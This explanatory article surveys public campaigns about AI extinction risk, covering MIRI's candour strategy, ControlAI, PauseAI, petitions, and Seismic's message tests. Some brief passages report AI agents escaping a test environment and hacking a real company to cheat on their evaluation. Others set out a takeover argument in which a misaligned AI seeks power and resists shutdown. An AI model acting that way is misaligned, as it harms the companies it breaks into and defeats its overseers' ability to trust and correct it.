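# Public campaigns about AI extinction risk: memes, paid creators, translation and how the message is received

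## What the campaigns say and who runs them

Public campaigns about AI extinction risk try to persuade ordinary people, rather than experts or officials, that advanced AI could kill all humans. Advocacy groups have run them since 2023, using memes, short videos, sponsored YouTube creators, advertisements, open letters and translated web pages. Most of the groups want the public to press governments to slow or stop developing the most powerful AI.

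Before the movement turned to the public, wealthy technology donors spent about a decade paying nonprofits to make the case about AI risk to elite institutions, and the people they persuaded went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. After ChatGPT's success, far more people began to talk about the subject. In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had spent most of its history on technical research, shifted much of its effort to reaching a broad audience.

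### The argument in brief

Nearly everything these groups publish rests on one chain of reasoning, though few items contain all of it. Written out, it runs:

1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. They say so openly. ControlAI, a British campaign group, warns on its site, *Superintelligent AI*, that one could arrive before 2030.
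2. Nobody can yet reliably set the goals of such a system. This is the problem of alignment: making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Developers train a model instead of writing its goals line by line, so they can test how it behaves but cannot be sure what it will pursue in a situation they never tested.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could gain power over people. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and a system that plans, persuades and programs better than people do would be good at getting them. It would also have a reason to stop people switching it off.
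4. People could then lose control for good, or die, because they stand in the way or because the system puts what they live on to other uses.
5. So governments should slow or stop the work until someone solves alignment. One superintelligence anywhere would be enough for disaster, which is why the campaigners want an agreement between countries.

The groups share the same chain of argument but differ on how likely extinction is. MIRI calls it the default outcome, while others call it a risk without giving a probability. Sceptics outside the movement mostly question the third and fourth steps. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Three months later, hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on their evaluation. The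 YouTube channel Joseph's Machines gives this episode as its reason for signing a petition on Team Human's *#TeamHuman* site. The break-in makes it harder to argue that AI systems stay where their makers put them, but it does not settle the much larger claim that one could overpower a civilisation.

Extinction risk means the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Some surveys also include permanent loss of human control, which respondents may find far easier to believe. Present harms are those that people already feel or expect soon from AI, such as job loss, damage to children and fraud. "Superintelligence" is the least clear of these terms. Most definitions are based on mental ability, but ControlAI defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The White House has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general since September 2026,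 as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. An American who hears of a ban on superintelligence may well think of an ordinary chatbot.

### A sentence, a book and a petition

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed.

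Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted the statement to be short so that experts who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. He told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message", and told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that in a long text "people might object to small details." Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few were from the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

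The short statement that suited the signers also suited mass circulation. At 22 words, it fits in a headline, a caption or the first seconds of a video, and nobody has to shorten it, so the wording stays the same as people share it. (Meyer remarked that his article quoted the whole statement.) It contains no technical terms. Readers can tell from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war how big the danger is supposed to be, without an explanation of how it would come about. With the names of the signers, several of whom are building the technology, the statement becomes an appeal to authority short enough to print on a picture. Hendrycks had the public in mind too. According to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that people deserve "to know what the stakes are".

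The sentence leaves out the whole middle of the argument and contains no demand. Meyer suspected that this attracted the company heads, who could sign without limiting their own options. He also objected that the sentence drew attention away from propaganda and bias, harms that anyone could already demonstrate.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025, makes a much stronger claim than the Center's signers, who had agreed only that a risk deserves priority. It forecasts that if anyone builds a superintelligence in the way companies now build AI, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating. In a passage that MIRI (2025) reprinted in its fundraising appeal, they call the default outcome lethal but "not hopeless", since nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still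 prevent it. They wrote the book for "key decision-makers and regular people".

The third text is a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. The first signers included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Glenn Beck and Stephen Fry (Hardin, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 2026). The petition had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered the launch, and 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaigning group Ekō.

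People can sign for reasons other than extinction, so the figure of 71,390 doesn't show how many expect it. The institute's preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost dignity and national security before extinction. Team Human's supporters also sign for different reasons. One popular creator signed "to protect the environment" and another to fight misinformation.

### The groups and what they ask for

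The Center for AI Safety made no specific demands in 2023, but in autumn 2026 it promised to deliver the signatures that Team Human collects to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The signatories demand "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's public face is a group of YouTube creators who, by the campaign's own count, have a combined 300 million subscribers.

The Future of Life Institute still wants its conditional prohibition, but now campaigns for it alongside other demands. *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, includes the text of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which lists the clause on superintelligence with demands for off-switches, independent oversight and honesty about what AI systems can do. Unions, churches and parents' groups have endorsed the declaration, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of ControlAI,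 PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation, among others. The institute's director of policy, Brakel (2026), also makes a more urgent request in *We must pressure AI companies*, for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

MIRI goes furthest, holding that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers solve alignment. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but it changed course within a few years. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt dangerous advances in capability but keep current, safe applications available, including the chatbots people already use.

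ControlAI wants superintelligence banned worldwide, and directs its campaign at legislators as much as at the public. It counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. It also wrote a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict its precursors (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

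Of these campaigns, PauseAI is the closest to a street movement. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*, and it has grown into a federation of local groups and national chapters. PauseAI (2026) asks for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist, and denies wanting a permanent stop. An earlier proposal, PauseAI (2024), set the threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Companies passed that threshold long ago, so a pause on those terms would have applied to models that people now use every day. A ban on superintelligence alone would not apply to those models, but slogans such as "pause", "ban" and "stop" don't make that difference clear.

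The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who took up AI safety. Its work focuses more on which worries about AI people already have, and which messages reach them, than on any particular law.

Independent creators also talk about the risk, and no one group sets the message. Drew Spartz makes films about AI safety for the YouTube channel Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. Hank Green, a far better-known science presenter, made a video that ControlAI paid for, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". Meme accounts, often anonymous, post jokes and pictures about the end of the world without listing any demands.

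### The formats

A meme is an image, joke or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, so its makers lose control of it. Short-form videos last from a few seconds to a few minutes and are made for feeds such as TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, where viewers can easily swipe to the next clip. In a sponsored long video, a group pays an established creator to cover the subject, usually for ten minutes or more, and so reaches an audience that came for something else. One such collaboration with ControlAI was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Some groups also train or fund creators through fellowships.

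MIRI turned to advertisements in 2026. Advertisements buy attention without relying on anyone's credibility, while open letters depend on the credibility of their signatories. Many open letters now end with a form, such as the one on Team Human's site, which asks for a postal code so that the campaign can forward each signature to the signer's representative.

Campaigns also reach readers abroad through translated pages, some more carefully translated than others. The Future of Life Institute offers French and German versions of its site and warns that some of the translations are machine-generated. Localisation goes further than translation by adapting a text to the idiom, references and conventions of a language community.

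### Chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, and the Center for AI Safety releases its one-sentence statement.
- 2024: MIRI begins to expand its communications team.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence.
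- March 2026: A coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups launches the Pro-Human AI Declaration, announced by Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*.
- April 2026: The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on creators finishing an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley.
- September 2026: Bills to ban superintelligence are before the public in both Britain and the United States, the subject of Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers ask for government support for Sobel's, and the government declines, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports. Senator Bernie Sanders unveils an American bill on the 23rd, covered by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
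- October 2026: The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covers the launch of Team Human.
- November 2026: Pause IA, PauseAI's French counterpart, calls a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand a treaty, according to Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*.

### Three positions

People who follow these campaigns disagree about whether anyone should run them, and how. Some want to tell everyone plainly that AI could cause extinction, arguing that people won't act against a danger they haven't heard of. Others would start with worries people already have, such as jobs and children, which may lead them to support many of the same laws. Critics, including some who take the risk seriously, think mass campaigns about extinction do more harm than good because they draw attention away from present harms, deepen political divisions or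 use up credibility.

Much of this quarrel is about facts, which concern four separate outcomes: how many people see a message, what they believe afterwards, how important they think the issue is, and what governments do. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. How much does a view matter if the viewer leaves after ten seconds or already agreed? How much of the five-step argument can a joke or a thirty-second clip convey? Do people's beliefs change afterwards? If they do, does the issue gain salience, meaning importance compared with other issues, or do people merely agree when a pollster asks? And does a message written for Americans work on readers in another language, who know different films, have different fears and would write to a different government?

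## The case for telling everyone plainly that AI could cause extinction

Advocates of plain warnings about extinction think that AI may well kill everyone, possibly within a few years, and that most people have never heard this from anyone who believes it. In their experience, softened warnings lead to weak laws, and audiences trust speakers who say what they think. They also expect AI companies to outspend any quiet lobbying effort, so they see broad public demand as the only way to counter the companies' influence. MIRI holds the strongest version of this view, and Nate Soares, co-author of its book, has defended it at length.

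The case for talking about extinction now depends heavily on how soon superintelligence could arrive. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and it forecasts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds it this decade. Given thirty years, a campaign could start with deepfakes or job losses and introduce superintelligence gradually. Soares replies in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that there is probably not enough time for that. Company heads were then talking of one to four years until AI systems outperformed human AI researchers, and Soares hoped they were wrong but did not know that they were. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer the gradual approach.

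### Why candour might work better than caution

Soares wrote his main essay on the subject, MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, in mid-2025 for people who already worry about AI, especially those who work in policy. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat extinction as a shameful topic if the speaker seems slightly ashamed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious threat. The speaker can also point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories share the worry. Soares wants people to be courageous in what they say, but he concedes that an arrogant or overconfident manner annoys people and can cause a backlash.

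Soares thinks campaigning on substitute worries fails for a related reason. Someone who campaigns on deepfakes or data centres' water use while privately caring about extinction will make arguments that sound slightly off, and listeners will decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Even a successful campaign gets the wrong law, because a rule against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company building superintelligence. Soares allows that the issues overlap a little, and that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems. But he has watched friends in policy promote such issues for years without, as far as he can tell, bringing a halt any closer.

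His test case is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters, some of them friends, to state the extinction threat openly and give the bill real force. After the veto, one of them concluded that this advice had been dead wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares looked instead at how politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz warned of falling behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that rules would entrench the existing technology giants. Neither was arguing about extinction, and Soares thinks bills like SB 1047 gave them no reason to, because annual reports are not what people normally ask for when they expect everyone to die.

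Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. It is poor evidence that soft messages cause weak policy, because a legislature that removed the mild penalties in the first drafts might have rejected harsher ones sooner.

Soares also recounts several encounters. At one dinner, other guests went no further than saying that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He thought superintelligence could wipe people out, and that the process could start within three years. The story shows that cautious advocates can underestimate their listeners, but it isn't evidence that plain speech changes minds, because the official held that view before anyone at the table spoke.

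The endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come closer to a test, because many of the endorsers had no earlier connection with Soares or Yudkowsky and some began as sceptics. Soares recalls that MIRI approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that the endorsements were filtered, since most famous people who got an unsolicited email did not answer, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Praise also does not imply agreement. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Defense Department's AI centre, and he remained sceptical that AI development was heading for extinction. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that courage working in 2025 does not mean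 it would have worked in 2023.

At the time, none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held it up in the chambers of Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). This is the direction Soares predicted, but one congressman is weak evidence, and AI had also improved a good deal in the meantime.

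MIRI recommends candour, but accepted in its 2024 communications strategy that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" as a result. It judged that a reputation as "straight shooters" mattered more.

### Why the public, and not only officials

Some officials already agree in private, but Soares argues that they lack the power to act until many more join them. This is his case for spending money to reach cinema audiences. A politician who agrees only in private also has good reason to wait until voters agree. The campaigns face opposition from super PACs, American political funds that can spend without limit on elections. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back several that accuse "doomers" of holding up American progress.

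It is harder to show that public demand is the only thing that could outweigh this money. Donors sympathetic to AI safety had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elites, so there was money on both sides. Alexander (2026) agrees in *Against SURA* that a global pause offers the best odds of survival, and that it became more achievable once ChatGPT had alerted the public. But Alexander objects that people who rely on SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", have no plan for a world in which the race continues anyway. In that world, safety-minded companies would need to be ahead and use their lead for alignment research. Alexander fears that some campaigners would give up this backup for a tiny improvement in the chance of a pause. The objection doesn't undermine the case for telling people about the risk, but it is a reason not to rely on that alone.

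### Talking to strangers

Jeffrey Ladish learned by trial and error to speak plainly about AI risk. He left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. A couple of years later, he decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. Nobody outside the field knew terms he used, such as "mesa-optimizer" (roughly, a trained system that has come to pursue goals of its own). So he practised in bars, airports and Ubers, where he introduced himself as an AI researcher and told people, "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he told an audience of video creators in Berkeley that people swore and asked to hear more.

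Ladish's account is good evidence that short words start a conversation better than technical ones. It is weaker evidence that they work in mass campaigns, because the strangers he spoke to could ask what he meant and he was there to answer. Soares's examples have the same limit, since they come from dinners, private meetings and readers of a whole book. He thinks candour works because listeners respond to the conviction of the person in front of them, which may not apply to an advertisement that people see without a speaker present.

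Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, says the obstacle is a "massive awareness gap with the public". People now get much of their information from online creators, and one video ControlAI sponsored has reached far more viewers than the group's own channel. If Miotti is right, the problem is that people haven't yet heard the warning from anyone they follow, not that they resist it.

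### Do Not Accept

In November 2026 MIRI tried to reach those people itself, with a film and a website called *Do not accept*. The campaign imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. Its advertising image is a close-up of a girl's eye with an X reflected in it. The site lists five terms, written as if by the AI companies, that the public has supposedly accepted: that AIs are already escaping control, that the companies don't understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, that "this will very likely kill everyone", and that they can't stop because someone else might build it first. The line "You don't have to accept this" follows each term.

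MIRI presents its evidence below the terms. It reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development it could not make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026. To show that rivals can agree to stop, MIRI points to the Cold War, citing sources on the Cuban missile crisis, the 1985 Geneva summit and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

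Some of MIRI's evidence is weaker. To show that nobody understands these systems, MIRI quotes Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's models, who credited the success of some variants to "divine benevolence". He was joking, in a 2020 technical paper, although he really didn't know why they worked. The first source MIRI lists for the claim that AI would "very likely kill everyone" is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, whose signers gave no view on how likely extinction is. Citing it for that claim is awkward for a campaign that depends on a reputation for candor.

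Visitors to the site give a name, an email address and a town, and can add a job title or a reason. They sign a message to the AI companies, "we do not accept these terms", which does not commit them to supporting any particular law. On its main site, MIRI goes further and asks people to press their representatives for an international pause and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

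MIRI made the campaign with an agency called Don't Panic, and plans to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. These details come from a trade article cited by rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk discuss it. The poster was glad that MIRI was spending money on communication but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, and rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse it with the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence". (ControlAI's campaign page explains the term in one sentence.)

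The larger complaint is that MIRI's film doesn't explain why superintelligence would lead to human extinction. An emotional advertisement normally shows something bad, makes viewers feel bad about it, and offers them a way to prevent it. The film makes viewers feel bad about extinction and then asks them to oppose superintelligence. According to rcc, the emotion can only persuade people that extinction would be bad, which they already thought. The explanation is on the website, but viewers have little reason to go there unless the film has half convinced them.

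Caleb Biddulph, replying on the forum, thought the film was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* and similar films that AI might kill everyone. Biddulph thought "artificial superintelligence" more or less explained itself, and that people who don't follow AI news wouldn't have heard of Trump's term anyway. Biddulph also argued that the movement has plenty of intellectual introductions, while many people respond better to an emotional appeal first and the arguments later. Another commenter, rcc, thought this overestimated the audience, because most people judge AI by bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, and so see no connection between it and *The Terminator*. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises looks like one that few people care about.

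Biddulph's reply defends the film but weakens Miotti's argument, because if viewers already know the idea, the film isn't closing an awareness gap. It works as a reminder, which is roughly how Herd defends it. Viewers who know end-of-the-world stories from the cinema could also mistake the film for entertainment when it is shown among the trailers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advertisement design*, a discussion of posters for the MIRI book, one commenter warned that people assume such posters are selling entertainment.

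No data seems to have been published yet on what viewers believed or did after seeing the film. The site keeps a count of signatures, but many signers may have agreed before they visited.

### From hearing to being moved

The awareness-gap argument rests on the assumption that people who have not heard about the risk will be moved when they do. Older surveys give some reason to doubt that. Noah Wilson, arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum that public outreach is highly tractable, cites one in which 67% of people thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans, yet 72% worried little or not at all about its risks. Wilson also cites a YouGov poll in which 17% called it very likely that AI would lead to human extinction and another 27% somewhat likely. Wilson finds this gap between belief and worry encouraging, reasoning that people already accept the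 premise and only need someone to spell out what follows. But if 44% already thought extinction at least somewhat likely, a lack of information may not explain why they aren't more worried.

In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former teacher who now works in communications at MIRI blames apathy, describing people who tell themselves that nothing can be done or that some adults in the room will take care of it. A more frightening message could strengthen the belief that nothing can be done. The filmmaker behind *Seat at the Table*, a short film about AI, thinks stories on the subject, including their own, tend to be so gloomy that they demotivate people.

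Even people who hear the argument at length may not be persuaded. Hank Green interviewed one of the book's authors and still leaned towards finding the idea silly. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the race to superintelligence might go. When an interviewer then asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. In a piece published by MIRI, Soares called this a good sign, since Vance was no longer treating AI as just another industry. That may be so, but Vance still had the same objection about China after reading the warning.

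A randomised experiment could show who is right. Researchers would first ask people whether they had heard the extinction claim, then show them one of four things: MIRI's film, the same film with a sentence saying what superintelligence is and why it might kill people, a message about jobs or fraud, or something unrelated. A month later they would ask everyone how AI ranks among their political concerns, whether they trust the people behind the message and which laws they support. If the plain film mainly changes the answers of people who had never heard the claim, Miotti is right about the gap. If agreement with the claim rises but AI's ranking does not change, ignorance was not the main obstacle. Comparing the two versions of the film would settle the dispute between rcc and Biddulph. The New York advertising allows a rougher comparison with a similar city, if someone surveyed both places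 before it began.

An experiment of this kind could not test Soares's claim about legislation. The bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States are better evidence about that claim, because they are much closer than SB 1047 to what he advised.

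## The case for starting with jobs, children and other present worries

Some people who share MIRI's fear of extinction think campaigns should open instead with what AI does to jobs, children and relationships. Once voters press politicians about those issues, campaigners would use the pressure to get rules that also cover the most dangerous systems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

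Advocates of starting with present worries accept that AI could kill everyone, but complain that years of saying so have not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but even the peak was low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose death led to a lawsuit over a chatbot. Searches mostly measure curiosity, and the advocates who cite these figures call them illustrative.

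### Why extinction might be hard to hear

Their psychological explanation has three parts, and the best known is the avoidance of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and people defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to their existing beliefs. If people react to AI warnings this way, a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch their attention and then lose it, and a starker warning would do worse than a mild one. The supporting studies deal with things like cancer care and advertising, not AI. Some of the paper's own examples also fit the theory badly. The paper lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public, and the story that sent people searching for AI regulation was also about a death. It attributes the film's effect to the millions of people who still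 remembered bombed cities in 1983. That may well be right, but then familiarity can outweigh the fear of death.

People are also bad at imagining exponential growth. If one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard doubles on every square after it, the last square needs more than nine quintillion grains. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people guess far too low, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to make scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, less convincing because the pace feels unreal. The laboratory evidence is solid, but it concerns estimates of quantities, so it could explain why people doubt that superintelligence is close but not why they would reject a warning that mentions no date.

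The remaining obstacle is that people have no personal experience to connect the risk to. They remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people know the idea from *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, which may make it seem like entertainment. If this is right, people will remember a story about a teenager or their own job better than a warning about extinction. But the classic experiments measured memory, not whether people take action such as writing to a member of Congress. The explanation also implies that the obstacle should shrink once something happens that people can picture.

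*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, repeats the paper's list but replaces this last item. The founder argues that moving stories need a victim to rescue and a part for the listener to play, and that extinction offers neither, so listeners feel powerless. If so, the remedy is to give people something useful to do, and a better example would not help much.

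Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they are inferring all this from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI messages. Another, simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely, as they do in several surveys the paper cites. The two explanations lead to opposite advice, because better evidence should make someone who doubts the claim doubt it less, but should make someone who is avoiding the thought of death avoid it more.

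### Worries in five countries

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed AI low among important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when Seismic asked about AI's effect on particular parts of life, 60% were concerned about it replacing human relationships and 57% about jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. While 33% thought AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind, 42% thought they did not.

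The paper takes this as a sign that people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable, not as a separate issue. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others, and the paper connects the difference by income to a wider distrust of institutions among people for whom the system isn't working. If people do see AI as part of these wider pressures, campaigners only need to show them how it affects the worries they already have, rather than create a new one.

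Worries differed between countries, even on the themes that did well overall. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the full report on the survey, half of Americans said that a partner's deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI would amount to infidelity, but only 37% of French respondents did. On jobs, Trippenbach and colleagues had contrasted anxious American workers with more optimistic Europeans, and noted that Europe generally protects workers better. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) reports a follow-up survey of 2,013 Swedes, which Futurion ran with Seismic in March 2026. Sweden is well known for protecting workers, yet the report describes worry about unemployment as more widespread there than in the five earlier countries. Swedes who expected AI to worsen unemployment outnumbered those who expected an improvement by about 30 percentage points,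 among men and women alike. The surveys were nine months apart, so some of the difference may come from the date and not the country.

The published accounts disagree about whether public concern over loss of control has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's. According to the LessWrong post, Seismic found that it had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of extinction. Differences in question wording could explain both results. Until someone shows that comparable people were asked the same question in both years, the fall is poor evidence that warnings about extinction backfire.

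Seismic also looked for the people most likely to act. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliders, each between two opposed statements. The researchers combined overlapping answers, then used a clustering model to sort people with similar positions into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were worried about AI, or felt their jobs were exposed to it, and were more inclined than most to take civic action. They concentrated on two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly, fear for their own white-collar jobs and protest more than most. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, better off and socially progressive.

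The World Guardians fit poorly with a theory based on personal stakes, because they feel their own jobs are fairly safe and worry instead about future generations, AI in warfare and threats to society as a whole. A campaign about extinction might reach some of them more easily than one about layoffs, but the message test that followed has no reported results for this group.

### Eighteen messages, best and worst

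For that test the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Using a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), they asked each person 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. People picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

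Forcing a choice has a real advantage. On an ordinary rating scale many people give everything a high mark, which makes messages hard to tell apart. The simplest way to score the choices is to subtract the number of "worst" picks from the number of "best" picks and divide by the number of times the message appeared. Here is an invented example, in which 1,000 questions all show the same four messages:

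| Invented message | Best picks | Worst picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 150 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Extinction | 150 | 400 | −0.25 |

The scores always add up to zero when every message appears equally often, because each question yields one best pick and one worst pick. So some message has to score negative even if all four would bring people out to protest, and one would still win even if all four were useless. Weapons and privacy have the same score here, but weapons divided people while privacy mostly drew little reaction either way. A campaign that needs majority support might treat those two alike, but one that needs a few thousand committed volunteers should not. In this example, the campaign seeking volunteers might also want to keep extinction, which 150 answers put first.

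In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children came next, and the scores of those three varied least, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. One message pulled down the average for mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people picked mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

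Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most demographic groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Transformer's later article *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, citing Seismic and describing existential risk as last on the public's list of AI *concerns* in every demographic. The test measured which messages people found to be better reasons to sign a petition, not how much each risk worried them. A person can worry most about extinction and still choose a message about children, perhaps because they think a petition about children might work.

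Messages about weapons of mass destruction got middling results. Avoidance of death and lack of personal reference should have hurt them too, because these weapons kill people on a huge scale and few Americans have any experience of them. The paper suggests that international tension at the time raised the scores. Another possibility is that people already believe such weapons could kill them, in which case belief matters more than the theory allows.

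The test is fairly strong as a comparison of these 18 messages, because each appeared roughly 3,500 times. The age groups are much smaller, so young people's slight preference for the extinction messages over two other themes could be noise. The test can't show that any message had an effect, because it had no control group and the researchers didn't record whether people changed their beliefs or took any action. They asked people to predict their own behaviour, which people do badly. The three extinction messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and each was as short as a slogan, with no room to explain why AI would kill anyone. Soares's case for candour depends on speakers having time to show that they mean it, so one-line messages in an online survey can't test it.

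Seismic also had a stake in the answer. It exists to make AI a public priority through media and data, and the paper recommends roughly the kind of work Seismic does. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a communications practitioner who admires the test still describes it as a single report arguing for one mobilisation strategy. That is a reason to look for other tests, preferably with different lists of worries.

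### A different list, and a real break-in

The closest comparison is a randomised trial reported in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI's harms and then answered questions about their willingness to act. The group explains in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that it tested 11 arguments and that extinction again came last. Extinction scored 14 on an index where the top argument scored 100. But the top argument was environmental damage, which was not among Seismic's six themes, and jobs scored only 58.

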